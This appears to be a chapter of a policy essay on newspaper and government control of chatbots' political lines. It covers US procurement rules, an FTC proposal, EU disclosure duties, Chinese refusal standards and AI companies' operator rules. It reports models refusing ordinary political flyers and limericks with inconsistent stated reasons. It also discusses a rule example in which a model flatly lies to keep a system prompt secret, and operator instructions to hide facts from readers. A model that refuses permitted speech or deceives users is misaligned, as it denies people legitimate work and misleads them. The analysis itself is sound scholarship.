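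In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt about whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform uses an AI tool to remove hateful posts and leaves the tool to determine what is hateful. The *Ledger* has a stronger case than that platform, since someone at the paper wrote down its views and told the model to express them. Specific wording is harder to attribute, because nobody at the paper chose the words "forced the minimum wage up". The AI company's training, the paper's prompt and the subscriber's question all contributed, and a court could reasonably attribute the sentence to more than one of them.

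Liability is also unsettled. A federal law, Section 230, protects websites from being sued over what other people post, but the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether it covers text that a model composes. If courts shielded the AI company and left the *Ledger* to pay for a libel, the paper would have a better argument for controlling what the chatbot writes. The AI company would have good reason to keep its veto if it had to pay instead.

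### "Woke AI" and what the government buys

The federal government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order Trump signed in July 2025, allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers don't deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers, unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them. The only example the order gives of a dogma to avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion, which is odd in a definition of neutrality.

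*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo by White House budget director Russell Vought, gives agencies instructions for carrying out the order. It requires them to write the two principles into every new contract for a language model. A vendor must provide at least its usage policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, user guides and a way to report bad answers. An agency can also ask for system prompts, the results of political bias tests and any changes made to comply with the regulations of a foreign country or a US state. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

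Agencies put the memo into practice in 2026. They had until 11 March to update their buying policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance in May. Agencies need to change contracts signed before the memo only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

None of these rules bind the *Ledger*. The order advises the government to be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace, and a newspaper may use a model that no agency would buy. The rules could still affect the paper indirectly. The US government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, so a company might adjust the model it sells to everyone in order to keep federal customers. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the memo bans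 no particular model and mostly requires information. A critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that the pressure is weaker than it looks, because vendors evaluate themselves and existing contracts are largely exempt.

These rules don't work well for a government chatbot that takes the administration's side. The memo covers a purchased model however an agency deploys or modifies it, so it should cover the models behind America.gov, including the site's refusals to name the winner of the 2020 election. But the penalties fall on the vendor. If the government wrote the instruction that caused a refusal, it would be both at fault and responsible for enforcing the contract. Citizens can't step in, because the order gives no one a right they could enforce against the government in court. Vought's memo lets agencies demand extra documentation for chatbots that serve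 the public, but doesn't require them to.

An administration could also use an exception to the neutrality principle. An instruction to present the president's view would arguably comply if users could easily read the instruction, just as the *Ledger*'s chatbot attributes its opinions to the paper. The exception would not excuse a false or evasive answer to a factual question.

The First Amendment does little to limit the viewpoint of a government operator, since US courts let a government promote its own policies without giving equal time to critics. However, Congress's annual spending laws forbid agencies to spend money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda", which federal auditors take to include purely partisan material. Taxpayers who dislike America.gov's line can't stop paying for it, as *Ledger* subscribers can by cancelling.

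### From buying models to policing them

In July 2026, a year after the order, the administration moved towards regulating the private market, which it had been hesitant to do. The FTC (2026), the federal consumer protection agency, proposed treating an AI company's undisclosed ideological steering as a form of deception. It voted 2–0 to publish the proposal and gave the public until 31 July to comment. It seems not to have issued a final version yet.

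According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a company might break the law by steering answers towards aims that users didn't request and wouldn't reasonably expect. It could avoid this by disclosing the model's aims prominently and persistently enough to change what people expect. The *Ledger*'s chatbot, which attributes its view in the answer, would probably meet that standard. A secret instruction to leave out job losses looks much more like the FTC's target. However, the proposal is about AI companies, and it is unclear whether a newspaper that writes such an instruction would count as one.

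The proposal is partly sensible, because hiding a slant from people who expect neutrality misleads them. But the FTC would have to decide which answers are distorted. EFF calls the proposal a viewpoint-based restraint on speech and argues that its disclaimers would compel companies to speak, though it thinks other disclosure rules could survive in court.

CyberScoop, a technology news site, reports that the International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, found little practical guidance in the proposal. America First Legal, a conservative group founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, wanted the proposal adopted in full, claiming that OpenAI and Anthropic have programmed their models to treat progressive values as neutral.

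There is little evidence that companies do this. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. The agency has also overreached before. In 1978 it planned to limit advertisements for sugary food on children's television, and Congress then cut back its powers (Techdirt, *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, 2026).

The FTC also argues that federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and names Colorado's AI law as one that appears to push companies to alter their models' answers. If that argument succeeds, Calder's legislature would have less room to write its own rules, whichever party controlled it.

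### Europe's exception for editors

The European Union regulates who takes responsibility for AI-written text, not its politics. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it. The duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

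The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirms that this duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Some reports of a delay concern a different duty, which requires AI companies to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output. Amendments to the Act, which entered into force on 27 July according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, gave the companies more time to do this for systems already on the market. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) gives the new deadline as 2 December 2026 and the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that the extension doesn't cover the other transparency duties. Publishers therefore had no extra time, and the extension for AI companies has now ended.

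The exception is narrow. The European Commission (2026) expects the reviewer to examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. A spelling check isn't enough, and neither is "the mere existence of an editorial policy". If the *Ledger* had an Irish edition, it couldn't claim that its system prompt amounted to editorial control. If AI reworked an article after the editor had approved it, the paper would lose the exception for that article. The paper would also have to publish who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

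Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies that sign the voluntary code may rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards to help prove that they comply.

The biggest gap in the labeling duty is the newspaper chatbot. An AI summary of a town council decision on a newspaper's website needs a label unless an editor has checked it. But a news summary that a chatbot generates for one user doesn't count as published, so the duty doesn't cover it, even if thousands of subscribers get nearly the same one. The Act separately requires chatbots to make clear that users are dealing with AI. Neither rule requires disclosure of a political slant. For example, an AI-written article that leaves out the restaurant study needs no label if an editor has checked its facts, while a balanced summary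 that no editor has checked needs one.

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, forbids governments to interfere in the editorial decisions of media companies. It also expects news companies to let editors make decisions freely within the outlet's established editorial line. On that approach, an owner may decide that the *Ledger* is conservative, but shouldn't slip a sentence into the chatbot's prompt to bury a story about a friend. News outlets now make some of their editorial decisions in the prompt, so editors should control it.

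The Act also gives publishers some protection from large online platforms, which must generally give a media company their reasons and time to reply before they suspend its content. To qualify, a publisher has to declare that it doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. But a firm that only supplies a model to a newspaper isn't acting as such a platform, and nothing in the Act seems to give a European newspaper a right to a model that will argue for its political views.

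### When the state sets the line

In China, the government's authority overrides that of publishers and AI companies. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion of state power. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

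In February 2024, Chinese standards officials published a technical document that turned these principles into a test. A company must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company must keep another 500 that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A company therefore can't comply by making its chatbot avoid politics. The model has to give acceptable answers, which makes this a full editorial line.

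Government restrictions may also affect models built elsewhere. In March 2026, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. (The Oversight Board is the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions.) The study used seven requests, such as writing a protest flyer, composing a satirical limerick or saying whether a government deserved support. The requests were about leaders and institutions in five places that actively punish political criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The study collected 13,524 answers in English.

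When the researchers asked for flyers and limericks, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Calvert reports a rate of 45% for China. Some of the models' explanations were unreliable. A model would cite a policy against criticising named leaders when asked for a flyer about Xi Jinping, then write one about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro declined to produce anything that "violates lèse-majesté laws", the Thai laws against insulting the king, although the request came from Australia.

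The Board worries that this amounts to censorship by proxy, and gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China. The experiment doesn't quite test that case, because the flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the place being tested, such as Thailand. It was reasonable to infer that someone would hand out the flyer there and risk prison. When models advised against joining protests in restrictive countries, they often cited legal and physical danger, not approval of the government. Concern for the user explains less about the limericks, which didn't mention a protest.

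The Board couldn't establish why the models behaved this way, but suggests training data, safety training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that supports the training data explanation. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it said China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese it said the answer depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. But China's government controls the country's media and has filled much of the Chinese-language web with its views, and a model trained on that text absorbs some of them.

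For a newspaper, the cause of these refusals matters less than the fact that it can inherit them without knowing. The researchers gave every model a system prompt telling it to follow the user's instructions exactly, and the gap still appeared. A *Ledger* columnist who asked for a limerick about the Saudi crown prince might be refused. The Board wants AI companies to publish government requests that affect their models, and to tell users when a law or official pressure has shaped an answer. Those rules would be useful, but a company can't disclose a restriction it doesn't know its model has learned.

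### Can a refused publisher go elsewhere?

OpenAI relies on competition to discourage operators from restricting their users too much. Competition could also constrain AI companies. If OpenAI refused the *Ledger*'s editorial line, the paper could switch to Anthropic or Google, so no single company's refusal would amount to censorship.

This works if the companies refuse different things. Suppose each of three companies refused one partisan prompt in five, independently of the others. All three would refuse the same prompt one time in 125 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If their refusals were identical, all three would refuse one prompt in five, and having three suppliers would be no better than having one. The companies' published rules differ. For example, a campaign group that OpenAI's policies exclude can now use Claude. But the companies' models behave more alike. The Oversight Board found its gap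 across ten models, and the 11 models that Amayuelas and colleagues tested leaned the same way on some subjects.

There may also be fewer suppliers than it seems. Many businesses get models through a large cloud company instead of directly from the maker. The Oversight Board's researchers accessed all ten of their models through Google or Microsoft, both of which offer additional content filters. A newspaper that switched models might still depend on the same cloud company and its terms.

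How hard it would be for the *Ledger* to switch depends on what it has built. It could paste its system prompt into a rival's model in minutes, but would have to test the answers again. The archive belongs to the paper, but the index that the software searches might need rebuilding. The paper usually couldn't take a fine-tuned model with it. It could keep the training examples, but would have to pay to repeat the training elsewhere and check the result. The papers that have invested most in a distinctive voice would therefore find it hardest to switch.

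Open-weight models with irrevocable licences provide a fallback. The *Ledger* would need engineers and machines, owned or rented, and might have to accept a less capable model. It could also exchange one unwanted line for another. DeepSeek's models are free to download, but Alali and colleagues found that they kept to the Chinese government's position on Tibet under every kind of pressure. Retraining can weaken this tendency. In February 2025, Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had trained to answer questions on about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. A small newspaper in Calder couldn't easily retrain a model this way, but it could download Perplexity's version.

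So a refusal by one company probably wouldn't keep an ordinary conservative or progressive newspaper from running a chatbot. That weakens the publisher's complaint, but also the AI company's main reason for refusing. If the *Voice* can get a more permissive supplier to follow its instruction to hide job losses, the first company has kept its own model out of the deception, but the *Voice*'s readers are no better informed.

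## Where should the AI company's limits override the operator?

An AI company can't stop the *Voice* from using a rival's model to mislead its readers, but it still has to decide what its own model will do. There are four main views on this, and each would give Calder's newspapers a different amount of freedom.

### Four positions

Deference means the model follows the operator within the law. OpenAI comes closest to this view among the large AI companies, although its root rules set some limits. OpenAI (2025) compares AI to basic internet infrastructure, and says it therefore imposes fixed rules only when they are necessary for the broad range of people who will use its models. A phone company doesn't check whether its callers are telling the truth, and few people would want it to. Courts already deal with libel and fraud, and unlike a model, they hear both sides and allow appeals. But the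 law forbids very little political falsehood. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a lie about what a minimum wage study found would probably be at least as safe from prosecution.

Neutrality means that the model gives balanced answers in every product, whoever runs it. Hardly anyone proposes this for newspapers. The closest existing examples, such as OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT and the British rules that require broadcasters to be impartial, cover only particular products. The best argument for extending them is that people use chatbots much as they use reference books, and they would find it hard to trust a reference book whose politics depended on where they read it. Neutrality would also let the AI company avoid deciding which slants are acceptable, but the company would have to define balance for every outlet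 at once.

A factual limit lets the operator choose opinions and emphasis but not facts. Journalists have defended this division for a century. C. P. Scott, editor of the *Manchester Guardian*, wrote in 1921 that "comment is free, but facts are sacred", and the code that most British newspapers follow lets them campaign as long as they distinguish comment from fact. A factual limit would let the *Ledger* and the *Voice* disagree about the same two studies. Anthropic comes closest to this limit, because its constitution lets operators set a viewpoint but not deceive users with false information. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wants OpenAI to adopt a top-level rule against lying. One of his exceptions would let an operator tell the model to answer as if it didn't know a particular fact, so the *Voice* could still hide the study of young restaurant workers.

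Under a disclosure rule, the operator can choose any editorial line as long as readers know about it. The FTC's proposal takes roughly this approach, and thezvi suggests a visible label whenever a model has permission to lie. This respects readers' choices, and nobody has to judge what is true. However, readers often misjudge how much to discount a known slant, and a label doesn't give them the facts that were left out.

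An AI company could combine a factual limit with disclosure, and the *Ledger*'s original prompt would satisfy both.

### Whose view is it?

A model that argues against the minimum wage for the *Ledger* and for it at the *Voice* might seem insincere. The sociologist Erving Goffman offered a useful way to think about this. He separated the person who utters words, the person who composes them and the person whose position they express. When a press secretary reads out a statement that a colleague wrote for the president, only the president is committed to it. The *Ledger*'s chatbot both composes and delivers the answer, but the position is the paper's, so the model isn't lying about its own views. (Whether a model has views of its own is a separate question, and readers can be misled either way.)

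This defence works only if the reader can tell whose position the model is stating. In OpenAI's example about affirmative action, the model answers only "No", which reads like its own conclusion. "The *Ledger* opposes it" would express the same opinion and make clear whose it is.

OpenAI uses a similar idea in another example, where a user wants invented government statistics for a satirical article. The model may supply them because "it's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth." Subscribers to the *Ledger* expect conservative opinions, but they also expect the studies it cites to exist. These expectations are the best reason to treat opinions and factual claims differently. An opinion attributed to the paper is an honest report of the paper's position, but a false statistic misinforms readers even when it is attributed to the paper.

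Supporters of deference would reply that the operator alone is responsible for sincerity, as a printing press owner is. That is easier to accept for a press, which prints only what someone has already written, than for a model that writes the text itself.

### Ghostwriter, journalist, advocate or civil servant?

People often answer this question by comparing the model to someone with a familiar job. Each comparison gives limited support to one of the four positions.

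The comparison to ghostwriting supports deferring to the operator. A speechwriter can write for a tax cut one year and against it the next, and nobody calls that lying, because a politician reads the speech, changes it and takes responsibility for it. The comparison works well when an editorial writer asks a model for a draft. It works poorly when a subscriber talks to the model, because the model answers the subscriber directly and nobody at the newspaper approves the answer first.

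The comparison with a staff journalist, who follows an editorial line but also has professional standards, supports a factual limit. Since 1935, French law has let journalists resign with severance pay if their paper's outlook changes markedly. Journalists can also argue with an editor or tip off a rival, so an owner who wants to suppress a story has to involve people who may reveal it. With a chatbot, the owner needs only one sentence in a prompt that few people ever see. An AI company's limits could partly replace the check that staff used to provide. But a model usually has only its training and the text in front of it to work from, so it can't phone a source or remember what an editor cut last week, as a journalist can.

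Comparing the *Voice*'s chatbot to a lawyer counts against the instruction to hide job losses. Lawyers may argue for clients they privately doubt, and the American Bar Association's model rules forbid them to tell the court whether they personally think a cause is just. They usually needn't volunteer harmful facts, because the other side has its own lawyer. But when only one side appears before the judge, the rules require the lawyer to reveal all the material facts, including the harmful ones. A private conversation with the chatbot is much like that kind of hearing.

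The comparison with civil servants is supposed to support neutrality. British civil servants are impartial because they serve governments of different parties equally well, and they spend much of their time explaining policies that the opposition dislikes. By that standard, a model that argued equally well for both Calder papers would be impartial. But civil servants also refuse party-political work, and endorsing a candidate looks a lot like that. They also may not knowingly mislead the public for a minister.

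OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service agent who has studied a training manual and shouldn't reveal its text or even its existence. The comparison works less well for news than for a shop, because a shop's customers know that the agent represents the shop, while news readers may not realise that the answer reflects anyone's interests.

### Six cases

OpenAI published a new version of its rules on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes five core values and the company's aim of having models show good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company also adjusted some defaults, but operators still direct their own applications within OpenAI's boundaries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the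 versions and found that the red lines were unchanged and the chain of command was fundamentally the same. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases.

The last column of the table applies the October 2025 wording, so some details may have changed.

| Case | Deference | Neutrality | Factual limit | Disclosure | OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
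| Opinion column for the editorial page | Write it | Give both sides | Write it, with accurate facts | Write it; the page is the notice | Write it |
| News summary that omits a scandal about the owner | Omit it | Include it | Unclear | Omit it and say so | Omit it, but perhaps signal the gap |
| Instruction to deny human-caused climate change | Deny it | Refuse | Refuse | Deny it as the paper's view | Probably deny it, though usage policies may forbid this |
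| Instruction to say a certified election was stolen | Say it, unless it is libellous | Refuse | Refuse without strong evidence | Say it as the paper's view | Unclear; a red line may apply |
| Reader asks "Are you neutral?" | Give the operator's answer | Say that it tries to be | Don't claim to be | State the line | Be honest or decline, unless told to lie |
| Party-funded site posing as local news | Write the articles | Write balanced articles | Write accurate articles | Refuse until the site names its funder | The model writes them; usage policies forbid campaigning |

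Opinion columns are the easiest case, and they are a reason not to require neutrality in every product. A newspaper editorial is meant to take a side, readers know that, and an editor approves the text. A supporter of neutrality could exempt drafts, but would then need a way to tell a draft from a finished answer.

An instruction to hide a scandal is harder to judge. Suppose the *Ledger*'s owner is under investigation for bribing a planning official, and the chatbot's prompt includes "Do not mention the investigation into our owner." If a subscriber asks for the morning's news and gets an accurate summary without that story, the chatbot hasn't broken a rule against false statements, and newspapers leave out most stories every day. But if the subscriber asks whether the owner is in legal trouble and the chatbot describes his gifts to the children's hospital, the answer is deceptive even if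 the description is true.

OpenAI has a root rule that may help. The model must not quietly apply an operator's instruction that materially changes an answer if doing so would mislead the user, unless the operator has explicitly marked the instruction as confidential. In OpenAI's example, an operator wants only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles before it gives the distance in kilometres. By the same reasoning, the *Ledger*'s chatbot should say that it can't discuss the owner, and the *Voice*'s should say that it has left out some findings on jobs. In the affirmative action example, however, the model applies the operator's instruction without telling the user, and OpenAI doesn't explain how that fits with the rule. An operator can also avoid the rule by marking its instruction confidential, and operators with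 the most to hide have the strongest incentive to do this.

OpenAI is stricter when a government requires the omission. If local law makes the model leave out something that OpenAI's own limits would allow, the model must state in every affected answer what kind of information is missing and why. A similar notice from the *Ledger* might read, "The paper has asked me not to cover its owner." It would reveal no trade secret, and the subscriber would know to look elsewhere.

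Climate change shows the weakness of disclosure. In 2021 the UN's climate panel called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet. "The *Ledger* believes that humans have not warmed the planet" could be an honest report of the paper's view, but it would still misinform the reader. A factual limit would stop the chatbot from endorsing the claim while letting the paper argue that Calder's carbon tax costs too much or that richer states should act first. For the slightly different case of a columnist who wants help arguing for the denial, OpenAI's example about Stalin suggests a compromise, in which the model writes the argument but includes the main fact against it.

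Even if an AI company defers to operators on political viewpoint, an instruction to call an election stolen might break the law. In April 2023, Fox News agreed to pay $787.5 million to settle a defamation suit by Dominion, a maker of voting machines, over false claims that the company's machines had helped to rig the 2020 election. A claim that accused no particular company or person would be legally safer. OpenAI's promise not to allow the erosion of civic participation gives it a reason to refuse such an instruction, but its rules don't mention this case.

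But certified results can be wrong. A Florida judge threw out Miami's 1997 mayoral election because of absentee-ballot fraud, and an appeals court gave the office to the other candidate. A chatbot that treated certification as proof would have been wrong in that case. A better limit would require evidence for the claim and let the chatbot report allegations as allegations, along with what the courts have found.

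When a reader asks whether the chatbot is neutral, the right answer under OpenAI's rules depends on what the operator wrote about confidentiality. OpenAI doesn't let a model lie to protect instructions that are only implicitly confidential, so the *Ledger*'s chatbot should admit to its editorial line or decline to answer. If the operator has marked the line as strictly confidential, the model should start by declining. But OpenAI prefers an outright lie to revealing confidential information. In one example, a user keeps probing for a secret instruction, then demands a yes or no on whether the model has recently seen the instruction's opening words. OpenAI marks a false "NO" as the correct answer.

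OpenAI expects such exchanges to be extremely unlikely in normal use and thinks they typically come from people trying to trick the model. That may be true of questions about forbidden words, but a subscriber who asks whether a newspaper's chatbot has political instructions isn't trying to trick it. If the subscriber keeps asking, the chatbot could apparently flatly deny having them.

The fake local site is the one case that a rule about content can't solve, because each article might be accurate and even balanced. The site deceives readers through its name and by not disclosing who funds it. A model helping to write a story about a school board meeting can't detect that a party pays for the site. Of the four positions, only disclosure addresses this problem, and someone other than the model would have to enforce it.

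### Where do facts end?

The most serious objection to a factual limit is that nobody can cleanly separate facts from values, and a chatbot can mislead people without violating the limit.

Whether Calder's wage increase cost jobs is partly a matter of judgment, because the answer depends on whether a 3% fall among young restaurant workers matters when total employment didn't measurably change. Words such as "riot" and "terrorist" both describe and judge. Even professional fact-checkers disagree on some claims. In 2018, the political scientist Chloe Lim compared two American fact-checking services and found that they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on claims in the middle, such as those rated "half true".

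Whoever sets the limits also gains power over the debate. thezvi makes this point about OpenAI's exception to neutrality for violations of fundamental human rights. The model may take a side on issues that count as such violations, so activists have a strong incentive to get their own issue counted. Companies would face the same pressure over what counts as a settled fact, and they can be too confident. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that the covid-19 virus was man-made. It stopped in May, when the virus's origin was still an open question.

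These examples support a narrow limit, but they don't show that a limit is impossible. It is hard to say when a half-true claim becomes false, but "no study has found any job losses" is false in Calder, since a study there found some. An AI company could restrict its limit to claims that clearly contradict strong evidence, such as the contents of a published study or an official count that no court has overturned. It would treat less clear-cut claims as opinion and attribute them to the paper. This would let through a good deal of misleading material, but that is probably worth accepting to keep the company out of ordinary politics.

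The other half of the objection, that true facts can mislead, is harder to answer. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) studied links about covid vaccines that Facebook users saw in early 2021. They estimated that unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines did 46 times as much to reduce people's willingness to get vaccinated as the misinformation fact-checkers had flagged. The flagged posts were more persuasive per view, but far fewer people saw them. One of the most widely viewed stories was a *Chicago Tribune* report about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. The headline was accurate, but many readers took it as evidence that the vaccine was dangerous. A chatbot could produce the same effect by repeatedly choosing accurate stories like this one.

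A rule against leaving things out can't work either. A 65-word answer omits nearly everything, and as thezvi points out, everyone wants facts selected for relevance. The limit should depend on whether an omission deceives. The US Supreme Court drew a useful distinction in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), holding unanimously that under one securities fraud rule, a company can be liable for a half-truth but not for pure silence. The Court compared silence to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

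For a chatbot, the test could be whether an omitted finding would materially change the answer to the reader's question. The *Voice*'s original answer passes because it mentions the young restaurant workers, though rather late. The answer that omits them fails, and so does the one about the owner's gifts to the hospital. A recommendation to read about the night cleaner passes because nobody asked for a complete list of stories.

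Applying this test still requires judgment, particularly for a vague request such as "tell me about the wage increase". The test also doesn't limit which stories an operator chooses, although the experiment in which Fox viewers watched CNN suggests that story selection can strongly affect what people know. An AI company that tried to control that selection would be making the operator's editorial decisions.

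Journalism codes rely on people to interpret vague standards. The British editors' code requires newspapers to take care not to publish "inaccurate, misleading or distorted information", and a committee applies that standard after publication, once it has heard from the paper. A model would have to apply the same standard alone, within seconds, and before anyone had complained.

### What a model can check in one conversation

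OpenAI acknowledges that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and that it rarely has information about how people will use its output or what safeguards exist elsewhere. The interaction alone is enough to identify some of the six cases. The model can see an instruction to deny climate change or to hide a study, and it can compare a draft answer with the articles it has just read. It can also detect when "Yes, I'm neutral" contradicts its prompt.

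The model can't tell who funds the site, what the archive search left out, how the operator edits the text, or whether a slant runs through hundreds of answers. Its information about recent events may also be out of date, so it should be slower to contradict a newspaper about last night's vote than about a study from 2019. The newspaper's reporters may well have information the model lacks, because their job is to find out new things.

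### Refusals, notices, contracts, reviews and audits

When a model can't fulfil one instruction in a prompt, OpenAI generally wants it to say so and follow the rest. The *Voice*'s chatbot could drop the false sentence about studies and still argue for higher wages. Refusal is the only method that acts before the reader sees anything, but it depends on the model reliably following its maker's rules. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between AI companies' published rules and their models' behaviour, and gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

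Adding a correction or notice is gentler than refusing, and does less damage if it's mistaken. The chatbot might give the *Ledger*'s view on the climate and add that climate scientists overwhelmingly disagree. An operator's software could delete the notice before anyone saw it, but the operator would risk being caught. The AI company could pose as a subscriber and compare what the model wrote with what appeared on the screen, and a difference would be good evidence of intent.

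Contracts can cover things that the model can't see, such as the owner's identity or changes to the finished text. An AI company could require any operator that publishes news to name its main funders on its site. Contract terms like this only work if somebody checks for breaches.

Account review is the natural way to catch a fake local news site, because a reviewer can see who pays the bill, notice that six "local papers" share one account, and read a month of articles together. Review is slower than having the model refuse a request, and more intrusive, since a newspaper's requests may contain unpublished reporting or the names of confidential sources. Reviewers also can't read requests the company hasn't kept. An AI company should therefore start with public information, such as the published articles, and ask for private records only if that information gives it good reason to.

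Outside auditors are best placed to find a consistent slant, because they can ask hundreds of questions and don't have to trust what the AI company says about its own customers. They can also check whether the company treats conservative and progressive outlets alike. If it doesn't, it has little reason to publicise that. Auditors can't block anything themselves, so they need a company, a regulator or a rival newspaper to act on what they find.

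### Wrongly blocking an honest outlet

Every method of detecting deceptive operators makes mistakes, and because such operators are probably rare, even a fairly accurate method can flag more honest operators than deceptive ones. Suppose 10,000 operators publish political material and 100 of them are deceptive. An automated check that catches 90% of the deceptive operators and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones would flag 90 deceptive operators and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of the flagged operators would be honest.

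What the company should do with a flagged outlet depends on the cost of each mistake. If *p* is the chance that the outlet is deceptive, acting makes sense when

p > cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of missing a deception)

In this example, *p* is 90/585, or about 15%. If suspending an honest newspaper is four times as bad as missing a deceptive one, the company should suspend only when *p* is above 80%, so the automated flag falls far below the threshold. If adding an unnecessary notice is a tenth as bad as missing a deception, the threshold is about 9%, and a notice is worth adding. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each remedy works, but the general point doesn't depend on the numbers. Weak evidence can justify a notice, but before suspending an outlet, the company should have a person review the case and give the outlet a chance to reply.

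The mistakes may also affect one political side more than the other. Amayuelas and colleagues found that all 11 of their models favoured the same side on some subjects, including immigration, so an automated check built on such models might flag that side's opponents more often. An AI company's error can also affect many more newsrooms than an editor's. If Facebook's mistake of 2021 had been a rule inside a popular model, hundreds of newsrooms might have been unable to use their AI tools to investigate where the virus came from.

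Failing to catch an operator's deception also harms people, but they rarely know it. A newspaper will notice and complain if its model refuses an instruction, while readers of a fake local news site won't know to complain until someone exposes it. An AI company that listened only to complaints would therefore gradually defer more to operators.

### Should the limits vary with the setting?

Audience size is a poor reason to change what a model may say, even though a large audience raises the stakes. The model usually has no information about how many people use the product. Rivals and reporters also check large outlets, while a small site like the Kalamazoo Beacon may escape notice. Audience size is a better guide to where auditors should spend their time. The European Union similarly requires online platforms to pay for independent yearly audits once they have 45 million monthly users there.

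Elections justify tighter limits on a few facts. If a chatbot gives the wrong closing time for the polls, someone may miss the chance to vote, and a later correction can't restore it. Facts about where, when and how to vote are easy to check and have little to do with politics, so an AI company can strictly require accuracy about them in every product. It should not require neutrality of opinion before an election, because that would keep newspapers' chatbots from sharing endorsements when readers value them most. It should also avoid a blanket refusal to discuss elections, since America.gov's refusals kept people from learning who had won one.

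A stricter rule is easiest to justify for direct conversation, which tends to persuade people more than a written message does and which no editor or rival checks. If an edited article is wrong, the paper can at least print a correction for everyone who read it. The ban on clear falsehoods can be the same for articles and conversations. In conversation, the chatbot should also attribute the paper's opinions within the answer, mention any finding that would change the answer to the reader's question, and be honest about its editorial line when asked.

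Since the model often can't distinguish the two settings, the AI company could apply the conversational rules unless the operator declares that an editor will approve the text. The *Ledger*'s editorial writers would declare this once, in their drafting tool's system prompt, and get a one-sided column without notices. An operator could lie to the AI company about having an editor, but a specific false statement is much easier to prove than a slant.
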